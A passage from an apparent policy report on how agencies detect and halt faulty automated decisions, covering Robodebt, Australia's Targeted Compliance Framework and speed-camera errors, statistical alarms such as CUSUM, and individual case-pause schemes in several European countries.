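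DEWR did not announce the pause. It briefed the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office nearly five months later, in late November 2024. It also paused other penalties as it found problems with them. In September 2024 it stopped cancellations for failing to get back in touch within four weeks, and in March 2025 it stopped two more kinds of penalty. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) reported that the problems found that March affected more than 10,000 people.

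The partial pause removed the harshest penalties, but the framework's computer system was still used to suspend payments temporarily. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reported that it could not vouch for the decisions of the system, which had become increasingly unstable. After Deloitte's findings came out, ACOSS said that hundreds of thousands of people were still having their payments suspended each quarter. Even a short suspension may cause someone with no savings to miss the rent.

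Two of the paused powers returned on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Officials can again cancel payments when people fail to reconnect within four weeks, and suspend payments when people refuse work. DEWR expects the remaining powers to return in early 2027. The cancellation power causes most of the concern because it affects far more people than the 964. More than 80,000 payments were cancelled in a single year before the pause, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The Centre also objects that DEWR has not answered its questions about the new safeguards. The government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

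### Whether Australia learned from Robodebt

DEWR received its September 2023 warning only two months after the Royal Commission had reported its findings on ignored rulings and unfinished legal advice. The Australian Government later accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

In some respects the department did better. It stopped the cancellations itself, ten months after the warning, whereas Robodebt had continued for years until a court case. It then reviewed every cancellation made under the faulty rule, without requiring people to appeal first.

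But job seekers still had to do much of the work to put things right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) criticised DEWR for expecting people to track down old records to support further claims for compensation, even though the government had made the error. Under Robodebt, the government had also asked people for old payslips to disprove its figures.

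The Royal Commission even led DEWR to delay a safeguard. The 2022 law required the department's head to issue digital protections covering matters such as fairness, transparency and human rights. The department drafted them in 2022 and 2023, but after the commission reported, it postponed them to match the rules on automated decisions that the government was planning for all departments. It still had not issued them by August 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have issued them and revised them later.

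The department had learned something. It accepted that a warning from lawyers could justify stopping the system without a court order, but not yet that a draft warning about people's only income called for a decision within days.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | First clear warning | Stop | Time between them | What led to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice to DSS, 2014 | November 2019 | About five years | A Federal Court case that the government conceded |
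| MiDAS | Appeals that the agency lost, between 2013 and 2015 | August 2015 | At most 22 months | Probably a federal lawsuit |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Legal memo to managers at the tax authority, March 2017 | October 2019 | Two years and seven months | A change of course by the highest court |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | External lawyers' warning to DEWR, September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost ten months | The department's own decision, after draft advice |

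The intervals are only roughly comparable, because the Robodebt warning came before the scheme began and the Dutch date marks when a legal rule ended, not when every recovery stopped. Still, the only agency that stopped without a lawsuit or a new court ruling was also the quickest to stop, unless the Michigan agency first lost an appeal late in the period.

#### Complaints settled one by one

A tribunal decides only the case in front of it, so when a person won her Robodebt appeal, the tribunal set aside her debt but the software kept averaging other people's income. The Dutch tax authority could likewise treat the cases of the 232 families the National Ombudsman examined as a problem confined to one investigation.

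Settling a case can also end a challenge that might have overturned the rule. Madeleine Masterton challenged averaging in the Federal Court in February 2019, and Human Services then reduced her debt to zero. That left her with no debt to dispute, and the concession came only in a second case, brought by Amato. The department may simply have been correcting a mistake, but this delayed a ruling that would have helped hundreds of thousands of other people.

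An agency that waits for appeals can miss many people it has wrongly accused. In Michigan's final review of more than 62,000 cases, all involving people who had not appealed, about 70% of the fraud findings were wrong.

#### Savings already in the budget

In its 2015 budget, the Australian government expected Robodebt to raise A$1.5 billion. In 2018 it extended the scheme and counted on a further A$373 million. Stopping the scheme would have left a budget shortfall that ministers would have had to explain. By September 2019 Robodebt had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, a gain of only A$179 million before the refunds.

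In Michigan, the share of jobless people who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who had helped expose the false accusations and later became the agency's director, told Bridge Michigan that this was "baked into the system". His account supports the idea that the state wanted to pay out less, but new eligibility restrictions also lowered the share, so MiDAS did not cause all of the fall.

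Money does little to explain why the department kept the faulty rule in the Targeted Compliance Framework running for ten months. At A$1,445 each, all 985 unlawful cancellations would have come to about A$1.4 million, a trivial amount for a national benefit system.

#### Nobody responsible for the whole decision

A better explanation for the fault and for those ten months is that nobody at DEWR was responsible for checking that the software followed the law. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked the right question but accepted the answer.

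Each organisation had quality checks, but the checks could not catch this error. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and it did. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Testing software against its business rules can confirm that programmers built what they were asked to build, but checking whether it is legal has to start from the text of the law.

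Responsibility for Robodebt was similarly split between two departments. The Department of Social Services had the legal advice, while the Department of Human Services ran the software and received the tribunal's rulings. Each could regard the decision to stop as partly the other's responsibility.

#### Dependence on suppliers and old software

Michigan was still using MiDAS in 2021, when hardly anyone in the state government would defend it. The state later chose Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency expected to take two years. The agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) says the new system will give the agency easier access to its own data and let it make changes quickly, which suggests that both were difficult with the old one.

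That explains why Michigan kept the software, but it does not excuse the false accusations. In 2015 the agency stopped automated fraud findings and had trained staff make them instead, while MiDAS continued to process claims. An agency that says it cannot stop because it has no replacement may be confusing one harmful function with the whole system.

Old software can still make a fault slow to repair. DEWR's technicians discovered in April 2020 that the compliance system was keeping some job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. They found a related error the following year, and the two errors affected 1,165 people. The department did not release fixes until August and September 2023, and these created another error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties against 73 people. Experience like this gives managers a reason to be wary of changing the code, but it is a weaker reason to keep imposing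 penalties while they work out how to change it.

Contractors can add to the pressure in another way. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the government passed some Robodebt cases to private debt collectors, who had an incentive to mention the enforcement measures people might face. These collectors had no reason to check whether the debts existed.

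#### Fear of admitting illegality

Once an agency admits that a rule was unlawful, everyone it applied the rule to can ask for their money back. Managers may therefore prefer an uncertain legal position to a clear one. This would explain why DSS left the Clayton Utz advice as a draft and why Human Services did not appeal against rulings it disagreed with. Such a motive is hard to prove because officials rarely record it, and some may sincerely have believed that the scheme was lawful. But an agency confident of its position would normally want a higher tribunal to confirm it.

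Agencies can also stay silent about how long a fault was known after they stop it. In a note published with its quarterly statistics in late November 2024, DEWR said that in July it appeared cancellations had been applied incorrectly, and that it had "immediately stopped" them. That is true if counted from the decision in July, but the note did not mention that the external lawyers had raised the problem in September 2023.

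### The agencies' own defences

At the Royal Commission, counsel asked the manager of the Human Services appeals branch why she had not read one of the key rulings against averaging. According to The New Daily, she replied that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read them all. That is fewer than 33 decisions per person per year, though the staff had other work to do. The branch needed only a way to pick out the rulings which held that a calculation used in hundreds of thousands of cases was unlawful. The manager also admitted that she had not read the 2014 legal advice.

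A better argument for the department is that a tribunal's ruling on one debt did not bind it in other cases. But it could appeal a ruling it thought was wrong. If it did not appeal, it needed some other reason to think that averaging was lawful, and it had advice from 2014 that averaging was not.

The Dutch tax authority said that the law left it no choice. This defence was stronger than the Australian ones because the Council of State had agreed with it for years. But the Council needed no new law to change its position in 2019. The authority could have asked ministers to soften the rule much earlier, and the Council's rulings did not prevent it from compensating the families the National Ombudsman had identified.

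DEWR said it had seen no need to change any process because the 2022 amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. The government's explanatory memorandum partly supports this, since it said no process changes were intended. But it also described a power to spare people a penalty that was "not the appropriate response" to their failure, and officials could not use that power if the computer cancelled the payment first.

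The department also pointed to the time it had spent consulting its lawyers. Agencies do need legal advice before they abandon a policy, and a mistaken stop can be unfair to people they have already penalised, but this department could have paused cancellations while it waited for the advice. The amended law used the word "may", which allowed officials to cancel a payment but did not require them to. If the advice had favoured the department, a pause would have meant paying some people a few extra weeks of benefit, whereas waiting without one left people who depended on the payments without them for four weeks at a time.

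## Recognising a system fault from individual complaints

The external lawyers who warned DEWR had found a conflict between its software and the wording of the law. More often, an agency's first warning is one person disputing one demand. Staff then have to work out whether the mistake affects only that case or the same fault is causing others. In England, the company responsible for motorway speed cameras took almost nine months to do this.

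### One driver's dashcam footage

On some English motorways the speed limit changes with the traffic. Electronic signs display the current limit and cameras enforce it. After an upgrade that began in 2019, some cameras could switch to a new limit slightly later than the signs. For example, if the signs changed from 50 to 60 mph and a driver sped up to 58, a camera might still apply the old limit and record an offence.

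On 25 January 2025, Avon and Somerset police reported a doubtful offence on the M5 to National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads. Dashcam footage from a member of the public had exposed the error. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) describes the independent review that followed. The review found that 154 cameras had activated wrongly 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025. Tracy Westall, who led the review, wrote that the fault could have stayed hidden without the footage.

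The figures support her. Transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in December 2025, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that the affected cameras had activated about 6 million times in the same period. About one activation in 2,300 was therefore wrong, or one every three months at each camera. If drivers had challenged 6% of all activations, the rate at which Dutch drivers appeal, the police would have received about 1,700 challenges a week, varying by about 40 through chance alone. The fault would have added at most 13 challenges a week, which is well within that variation.

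National Highways first thought the problem was confined to one place on the M5, Auto Express reported. It told the Department for Transport about the problem in September but did not conclude that the fault was national until October. On 17 October it had its supplier stop sending the cameras' data to the police. At the average rate, the cameras would have activated wrongly another 400 to 500 times since the first report.

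Westall counted ten missed opportunities to deal with the fault sooner. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes her reasons, including limited use of data, incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale, and "voices not heard". In January, without waiting for a second complaint, National Highways could have asked which other cameras had received the same upgrade.

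### How few people complain

Some wronged people do not appeal even a severe penalty, as Michigan's unemployment agency found when it reviewed uncontested fraud findings. When fines are small, many people just pay. In Pueblo, Colorado, the state transport department set the wrong dates for a temporary 50 mph limit in a construction zone. KOAA's *Drivers ticketed due to administrative error in I-25 construction zone* reports 15,870 violations there between 1 August and 9 October 2026, all of which the department is dismissing or refunding. It owes refunds on 8,179 of them, more than half, because drivers had already paid. Drivers could see the speed limit sign but could not easily tell that the state had approved different dates.

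To complain, a person has to notice the error, believe she can prove it and think the money is worth the trouble. The evidence on the M5 came from someone who happened to have a dashcam. A person who struggles with the language of the notice, or who already has several debts, is probably less likely to complain, even though a surcharge would hurt her more. Appeals can therefore give a misleading picture of who is affected. If DEWR had looked only at appeals, it might not have learned how heavily its unlawful cancellations affected First Nations people.

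A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is accurate. Police in Longmont, Colorado, issued more than 16,000 camera citations in part of 2026, and a handful of drivers contacted them about apparent errors, according to CBS News' *Speed and red-light cameras in Colorado city of Longmont*. The cameras may have been nearly always right, but the same figures would also fit a system in which most wrongly fined drivers paid without complaining.

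Complaints also miss errors in people's favour, because nobody complains about escaping a fine they should have received. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* describes a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between the signs and the English cameras, which may also have let drivers speed unpunished just after the limit dropped.

### What other signals add

| Signal | What it misses | When it arrives |
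|---|---|---|
| Complaints | People who don't notice the error or decide to pay | Usually within days of the notice |
| Appeals | The same people, and those who miss the deadline or lack documents | Up to six weeks after a Dutch traffic fine |
| Overturn rate | Errors that the reviewer repeats by using the same faulty record | Weeks or months later, once reviewers have decided the appeals |
| Returned mail | Every error except a wrong address | Probably within a week or two |
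| Staff reports | Faults that look normal in a single file | At any time, if managers listen |
| Random checks of unchallenged decisions | Rare errors, and errors in the record that staff check against | At the next round of checks |
| Automatic comparison of two records | Errors for which there is no second record | Before the notice goes out, if the agency runs it then |

Returned mail can reveal a fault that complaints are unlikely to reveal. If a data import restores thousands of old addresses, the people affected cannot object to letters they have not received. A sudden rise in returned letters could alert the agency before it adds the first surcharge, although this count will not include letters that the new occupants throw away.

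Random checks can find errors that nobody reports, but finding a rare fault takes a large sample. If a proportion p of all notices is wrong and staff check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one notice in a hundred is wrong, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding an error. For a fault as rare as the English one, staff would need about 6,800 checks for the same chance.

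They would also need the right record. An officer who compared a driver's speed with the limit stored by the camera would have found nothing wrong, because the stored limit was itself wrong. She would have had to compare the speed with a log of the limits displayed on the signs. Software can make that comparison for every activation, which avoids the problem of sample size.

Automatic comparison could also have caught a much simpler fault in Alexandria, Virginia. Under state law, school-zone cameras there can issue citations only when children are arriving or leaving. ALXnow's *APD to refund, dismiss tickets after speed camera error* (2026) reports that one camera issued 115 citations outside those times between August 2025 and February 2026. That is about four a week, few enough to overlook among ordinary complaints. A program that compared the time of each offence with the permitted times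 could have blocked the first citation.

### Sorting appeals by their source

In an invented example, a system sends 10,000 notices a week and people normally appeal 6% of them, so the agency expects 600 appeals. One camera accounts for 300 of those notices and normally 18 of the appeals. A fault in that camera then adds 60 appeals a week.

To judge whether 60 is a lot, the agency needs to know how much the weekly count varies when nothing is wrong. If people appeal independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual random variation, is the square root of the expected count.

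| | Expected appeals | Actual appeals | Standard deviation | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 600 | 660 | 24.5 | 2.4 |
| Faulty camera | 18 | 78 | 4.2 | 14 |

Across the whole system, chance would produce an excess this large about once in 120 weeks, so a manager could reasonably wait for the next week's figures. At the camera, the excess is 14 standard deviations, which effectively rules out chance.

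In practice the system-wide figure is even less useful, because holidays, postal delays and news reports affect appeals everywhere at once. If such events typically move the appeal rate up or down by 5%, the excess across the system shrinks to about 1.5 standard deviations, while the excess at the camera is still almost 14.

An agency should sort appeals and complaints by device, because several faults came from just one or two cameras. In Ireland, the state auditor found that faults in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*). In Fort Collins, Colorado, all 477 misprinted citations came from a single unit, according to Denver7's *Fort Collins is dismissing nearly 500 speed radar camera citations*. The supplier, Verra Mobility, discovered that error itself.

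Sorting complaints by device would not have revealed the English fault, which was spread thinly over 154 cameras. The agency also needs to sort them by software version, by the rule that produced the demand and by the data feed that supplied the name or income. For example, if a vehicle register stops processing sales from one group of garages, the resulting appeals will involve many cameras but the same feed. People who complain won't know these details, so the system has to look them up using the fine's reference number.

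The agency could not tell from the appeals alone how many of the camera's notices were wrong. The 60 extra appeals could mean that 60 notices were wrong and everyone who received one appealed, or that all 300 were wrong and one person in five appealed. Staff can narrow this down by checking 30 of the notices at random. If only a tenth of the 300 were wrong, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong notice.

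Managers may prefer to wait until reviewers have decided the appeals, since people also appeal against correct fines. The Dutch target for a decision is 49 days. In that time, the camera in the example would trigger another 2,100 notices. The agency can act much sooner if it counts appeals as they arrive and checks a sample itself.

### An alarm that adds up small increases

A weaker fault might add only ten appeals a week, bringing the camera's total to 28. If the other cameras are equally busy, the system has about 33 cameras, and one will reach 28 by chance roughly every two weeks. An alarm set at 28 would often send staff to inspect a camera that was working properly, but a higher threshold might miss the weaker fault.

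A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up small increases over several weeks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. For the camera in the example, it would work as follows:

1. The agency works out the normal count from a period when the camera was working properly. Here it is 18 appeals a week.
2. It decides what increase it wants to catch, say a rise to 30, and sets an allowance halfway between the two numbers, at 24.
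3. Each week, the software adds the new count to a running total and subtracts 24. If the result is below zero, it resets the total to zero.
4. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level, for example 10.

If xₜ is the number of appeals in week t, the running total is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 24). In an ordinary week the total stays at zero, because 18 is less than 24. Suppose that the weaker fault begins in week 3:

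| Week | Appeals | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 + 17 − 24 = −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 + 20 − 24 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 0 + 28 − 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 27 | 4 + 27 − 24 | 7 |
| 5 | 29 | 7 + 29 − 24 | 12 |
| 6 | 28 | 12 + 28 − 24 | 16 |

With the level set at 10, the alarm sounds in week 5. An alarm based on each week's appeals separately, with the common threshold of three standard deviations above normal, would need 31 appeals in a week to sound and would still not have sounded by week 6.

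The agency has to choose between more false alarms and later warnings. The intervals below are approximate and assume that all 33 cameras have Poisson counts averaging 18 a week.

| Alarm level | False alarms across all 33 cameras | Warning of the fault in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One every two or three weeks | Week 4 |
| 10 | One every eight months or so | Week 5 |
| 15 | One every ten years or so | Week 6 |

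The faulty camera issues another 300 notices for each week of delay. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 10 seems worth an extra week's delay, because staff who get a false alarm every fortnight may start to ignore alarms. Raising it to 15 is harder to justify if an alarm only leads somebody to check 30 photographs. Real appeals vary more than a Poisson model predicts, so an agency should test its alarm levels on several years of its own records before relying on them.

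Some of the appeals caused by a fault arrive after the week of the notices. If the strong fault's 60 extra appeals arrived evenly over six weeks, the camera would produce 28 appeals in the first week and 38 in the second. The running total would be 4 after the first week and 18 after the second, so an alarm set at 10 would sound in the second week.

The method needs a reliable starting point. If a site is faulty from its first day, as may have happened in Pueblo, the agency will treat its count as normal. The method also works badly where few wronged people appeal, because the same number of wrong notices then adds fewer appeals to the total. Comparing each camera with its own history avoids judging every site against a busy road where people are confident about complaining.

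### The doubled fines in Colorado Springs

On 21 July 2026 Verra Mobility, which also supplied the English cameras, updated the software for speed cameras in Colorado Springs. The update changed internal location codes and doubled the fine from $40 to $80 at 34 of the system's 1,212 locations. KOAA reports that police staff noticed a wrong amount while reviewing citations on 1 September, six weeks later. By then the fault had doubled 2,764 fines, and drivers had paid about 700 of them.

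Complaints would probably have been slow to reveal this, because the drivers really had been speeding and few people know what the fine should be on a particular street. A reviewer who checked only the photograph and the speed would have upheld the citation. Sorting by camera would not have separated the wrong fines from the right ones. *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update* (Blyn, 2026) reports that the city has only two camera vehicles, which move from place to place.

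A weekly check of 100 randomly chosen citations, including the amounts, would probably have found the fault by the end of July. If 2.8% of the fines had been wrong, the same as the share of locations affected, each weekly sample would have had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The true share was almost certainly higher, because at 2.8% two vehicles would have had to produce nearly 100,000 citations in six weeks.

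A daily list of the average fine at each location could have revealed the fault even sooner, since the average would have jumped from $40 to $80 as soon as a vehicle returned to an affected street. Software could also have compared each fine with the type of place. The City of Colorado Springs' *Speed Safety Cameras Program* limits the cameras to school zones, construction zones, neighbourhoods and roads beside parks, and the wrong fines came from neighbourhood and park locations.

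The best time to find the fault was before 21 July. The city or its supplier could have run the old and new software on the same 1,212 locations and compared the fines. Any difference that nobody had asked for would have been a reason to postpone the update, and the comparison would have found one at 34 locations.

### When the evidence is enough to stop

An agency doesn't have to be sure that a fault exists before it pauses a camera or a rule. It has to weigh the harm of leaving a real fault running against the cost of a needless pause. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm it would do before the next review, and C the cost of pausing if nothing is wrong. A pause is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

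p > C / (C + H).

Suppose needlessly pausing the invented camera for a week would cost €3,000 in staff time and delayed fines. If the fault is real, running the camera for another week would produce 60 wrongful fines of €200, or €12,000 in total. The agency should then pause the camera once it thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault. If it expects all 60 people to eventually owe three times the original fine, the harm rises to €36,000 and the threshold falls to about 8%.

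Some harms are difficult to value in euros. Ministers in England knew in October 2025 that the fault was national but did not announce it until December, when a solution was ready. Lightwood said they had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement and affect how people drove. That risk should be weighed, because speeding can kill. But the delay also meant that drivers with old footage or doubtful fines did not know to come forward.

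A single complaint can raise the probability p sharply if the evidence points to a cause that other cases share, so the agency can estimate p without counting appeals. A driver's statement that she was not speeding is weak evidence of such a cause, but footage showing that a camera applied a different limit from the one on the sign makes a fault more likely at every camera with the same software. After such a complaint, the agency should test some of those cameras within days, or pause them if it cannot.

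After the first fault, the government in England needed less evidence to stop the cameras. Testing after the Westall review found a second potential problem from the same 2019 upgrade. National Highways calculated that the probability of the circumstances behind it was no more than 0.1%, and the government knew of no case in which it had affected enforcement. The Home Office nevertheless revoked the cameras' type approval in November 2026. Type approval is the official status that makes the cameras' data easier to use as evidence in court. The roads minister, Justin Madders, said ministers would not accept even a hypothetical risk of incorrect prosecutions. Under that standard, the M5 footage would have been enough to stop the cameras in January 2025.

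## Pausing one person's case and having a human check it

An agency may need weeks to find out whether a fault has affected other people. Meanwhile, the person who reported it still faces deadlines on the demand. For the driver in the invented case, a case pause would have to start with her telephone call, cover every fine that resulted from the wrong register entry, and last until an official had established who the car's keeper was.

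Public bodies rarely offer a way to pause one person's case and have a human check it. Several countries do have rules that halt enforcement for one person, but each rule solves only part of the problem.

### Appeals that suspend payment

Suspensive effect means that an agency cannot enforce a decision while an appeal against it is pending. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, an objection or appeal does not have this effect unless another law provides for it. Someone who disputes an ordinary administrative decision therefore has to comply in the meantime or ask a judge for interim relief, which requires paying a court fee and showing that the matter is urgent.

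The Dutch traffic-fine law is an exception, because an appeal to the prosecutor is free and halts collection. Drivers can therefore postpone payment for weeks or months by appealing, yet they appeal only about 6% of fines. This suggests that a free pause would not tempt most people to delay. The comparison isn't perfect, because many drivers may not know that an appeal postpones payment, and a telephone call is easier than an appeal.

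In Germany, an objection or court challenge to a government decision normally suspends it under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. The main exception for payment demands is public charges such as taxes and fees, which people have to pay even while they dispute them, because public bodies depend on the income. A payer can still ask the agency to suspend the charge. The agency should agree if there are serious doubts that the charge is lawful, or if paying would cause undue hardship that no overriding public interest justifies. If the agency refuses, the payer can ask a court to suspend the charge.

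German traffic fines are not public charges, and the authorities can enforce them only once they are final. A driver who objects within two weeks prevents her fine from becoming final, so she is better protected than a German taxpayer with an equally good case.

The "serious doubts" test would work well for pausing a case, because an official can apply it before anyone has proved the error. But all these rules require a formal legal challenge, so the hypothetical driver's phone call would not have protected her in either country.

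### A debt that lapses if the creditor stays silent

Italian law lets a debtor stop collection with a declaration and makes the creditor bear the risk of delay. Under Law 228 of 2012, as a decree amended it in 2015, she has 60 days from the collection agency's first notice. She must document one of five grounds:

- the claim had expired before it became enforceable;
- the creditor had already cancelled it;
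- the creditor had suspended it;
- a court had suspended or annulled it, in a case in which the collection agency took no part;
- she had paid before the creditor sent the debt for collection.

The collection agency must immediately halt all action on that debt and must pass the declaration to the creditor within ten days. If the creditor has not answered 220 days after the declaration, the debt lapses by operation of law. It does not lapse if the debtor relied on some other ground, if the claim had only been suspended, or if the judgment annulling it was not yet final.

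In most systems, an official's silence harms the person who complained. The Dutch prosecution service, for example, can extend its own deadline with an automatic letter, and the fine remains. Under the Italian rule, silence harms the creditor instead, which gives the creditor a reason to read the complaint. The rule's weakness is that someone may wait more than seven months to learn whether she owes the money.

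The driver in the invented case could not use the declaration straight away, because none of its five grounds covers a person who had sold the car. Until 2015 a sixth ground covered any other reason why a debt was not collectable. She would first have to get the fine cancelled. The declaration would then protect her if the collection agency kept pursuing the debt, which can easily happen when a correction does not reach every organisation.

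The law also limits abuse. A second declaration does not halt collection again. A debtor who submits false documents faces a penalty of 100% to 200% of the sum due, with a minimum of €258, and may also be prosecuted. An honest debtor whose documents are insufficient does not face that penalty.

### The Dutch noodstop

The Dutch scheme whose name means "emergency stop" serves people who cannot pay. In a letter to Parliament, *Preventie en bestrijding van stille armoede en sociale uitsluiting* (2020), the minister for legal protection (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming) announced that the scheme would start on 1 April 2020. People whose debts leave them no prospect of paying a fine can get a delay of up to four months, during which the CJIB stops collecting and adds no new surcharges.

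In return, she has to ask her municipality for help with her debts. If the municipality begins to stabilise them, the CJIB can extend the pause by up to eight months. The CJIB can also end the pause if she breaks the agreement. When the pause ends, she still has to pay, usually in instalments.

Parliament had asked the minister to pause only traffic fines. The minister also included financial penalties and compensation orders under criminal law, because it would make little sense to pause one debt while demanding payment of another from the same person. The same reasoning applies when one error has produced several disputed fines.

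At first the CJIB had no explicit legal power to postpone payment of traffic fines. De Wilde and Nauta explain that the traffic-fine law excludes the general Dutch rules on money owed to public bodies, which include such a power. The government had thought adapting the CJIB's work to those rules would be too large an operation. The CJIB therefore began the noodstop as a matter of policy while the minister prepared an amendment. In 2023 the minister's successor cited a provision of the traffic-fine law as the legal basis for the noodstop. The first surcharge normally applies automatically under the law, but the CJIB can therefore prevent it for one person by postponing payment.

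#### How many people used it

*Betalingsregelingenbeleid CJIB* (Van Dantzig, Korn and colleagues, 2023), a study for the justice ministry's research centre, evaluated the noodstop. The CJIB granted it 2,598 times in 2020 and 2,389 times in 2021. In 2021 it also granted nearly 274,000 payment plans, more than 100 times the number of noodstops.

One likely reason is that few people knew about it. The CJIB did not use the name on its website, except in a 2020 news item, and the scheme otherwise appeared only in formal policy rules. People had to phone, write or use the live chat to say they needed more time, and an employee then chose the arrangement that seemed to suit them. Even the debt counsellors the researchers consulted had little experience of the noodstop.

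| Situation after the first four months | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paying in instalments | 3,615 | 72% |
| Paid in full | 301 | 6% |
| Started a formal debt programme | 281 | 6% |
| Received the eight-month extension | 237 | 5% |
| Other, such as an appeal, bankruptcy or withdrawal of the case | 553 | 11% |

The CJIB extended 390 of the pauses, always by the full eight months. About 13% of those people then received still more time. Staff explained that these people had looked for help but were on a waiting list. If a pause depends on another organisation's work, the agency has to allow for that organisation's delays.

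The Minister voor Rechtsbescherming's *Preventie en bestrijding van stille armoede en sociale uitsluiting* (2023), the government's response to the evaluation, presented these results favourably, saying that 73% of people had agreed a payment plan after four months, often with debt help from their municipality. The evaluation does not support the word "often". Van Dantzig and colleagues did not know how many people with a plan had sought help, and could confirm formal help for only 11% of all those who received a noodstop. The CJIB also offers a plan to people who have neither paid nor found help when the pause ends, which partly explains the high number of plans.

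Nobody can calculate how often the CJIB refused a noodstop, because employees did not always record telephone requests and the files did not distinguish requests by debtors from those by their counsellors. Staff said they granted more than 95% of requests, but the reasons for refusals are unknown. The records therefore cannot show whether many people tried to misuse the scheme or whether staff turned away people who needed it. An agency that introduces a case pause should log every request from the first day, including those it refuses.

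#### Why it would not help the driver

Since January 2026, the policy rules in *Beleidsregels betalingsregelingen Rijk 2026* (Staatscourant, 2025) have allowed the same pause of four months plus eight for other state debts, including student debts and reclaimed unemployment benefit that other agencies have handed to the CJIB. A traffic fine can be included if the person also owes one of these other debts. The rules do not apply to someone who owes only traffic fines or criminal penalties, for which the minister laid down the noodstop in separate rules in 2021.

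The driver who sold her car may be able to pay €200, but she objects that she does not owe it, and the noodstop does not involve checking whether she does. It could even harm her if she mistook it for an appeal. Asking for more time to pay does not challenge the fine, so the six weeks for appealing could run out while she thought she was safe.

### Restricting the use of contested data

Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to disputed data rather than disputed debts. A person who contests the accuracy of her data can require the organisation holding them to restrict their use while it checks them. The organisation may still store the data but may use them only with her consent or for a few listed purposes. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction.

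In the invented case, the driver could make this request to the vehicle authority. She disputes the register entry that names her as the car's keeper. If the authority marked that entry as contested and stopped supplying it, the next photograph would not automatically lead to another fine in her name. Article 19 also requires the authority to report the restriction to organisations that have already received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

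This comes closer than the noodstop to what she needs, but it has gaps. The listed purposes include legal claims and important public interests, and an agency could argue that collecting a fine falls under one of them. A separate directive covers data that the authorities use to prosecute offences, so it is less clear how the right applies to a traffic fine than to a tax bill. Organisations normally have a month to respond to a request, but Article 18 sets no fixed deadline for checking the data. A restriction also doesn't cancel a surcharge imposed by another law.

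### Breathing Space in England and Wales

England and Wales introduced a debt pause called Breathing Space in May 2021. A debt adviser starts it after checking that the person is eligible. For 60 days, creditors must stop most interest, charges and enforcement, and they may not contact the person to demand payment. The scheme binds public creditors as well as banks, so it can cover council tax arrears and many debts to the tax authority. It excludes criminal court fines.

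The Insolvency Service, a government agency, keeps an electronic register and notifies the creditors, so a person in Breathing Space does not have to find each organisation and persuade it to stop.

A person can have only one standard pause in twelve months, which limits misuse. The adviser reviews the case about halfway through and can end the pause if the person has not kept up with current bills. Creditors can also ask for a review during the first 20 days, for instance if they think the pause is unfair to them. People receiving treatment for a mental health crisis can get a longer pause, lasting for the treatment plus 30 days.

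Advisers register tens of thousands of Breathing Space pauses a year, far more than the few thousand noodstops in the Netherlands, though the comparison is rough because Breathing Space covers many more kinds of debt. An adviser's check of each application probably reduces misuse, but it would slow down someone who only needs to tell an agency that it has the wrong name.

| Pause | Who starts it | What it halts | How long it lasts | Does anyone check whether the demand is right? |
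|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian declaration | The debtor, with documents | Further steps by the collection agency | Until the creditor answers, or 220 days | Yes, on five grounds |
| Dutch noodstop | The debtor, after contact with the CJIB | Collection and new surcharges | Four months, plus up to eight | No |
| GDPR Article 18 | The person whose data are wrong | Most uses of the disputed data | Until the organisation has checked them | Only the disputed fact |
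| Breathing Space | A debt adviser | Enforcement, contact, and most interest and charges | 60 days | No |

### A pause for someone who disputes the demand

A pause for wrongly fined people could combine parts of all four. Suppose the driver telephones the CJIB ten days after the date of the fine:

1. The employee who answers records what she says is wrong and opens a pause. It covers this fine and any others for the same car after the date of sale.
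2. The software stops the payment deadline, the appeal period and the surcharges. If bailiffs or police already have instructions, it sends them the halt and records their confirmations.
3. The driver receives a written notice that lists the fines and gives the date by which somebody will decide.
4. A reviewer has four weeks to obtain evidence of the sale.
5. The pause ends with a decision that gives reasons. If the fine stands, the deadlines resume with the days she had left, and she has at least two weeks.
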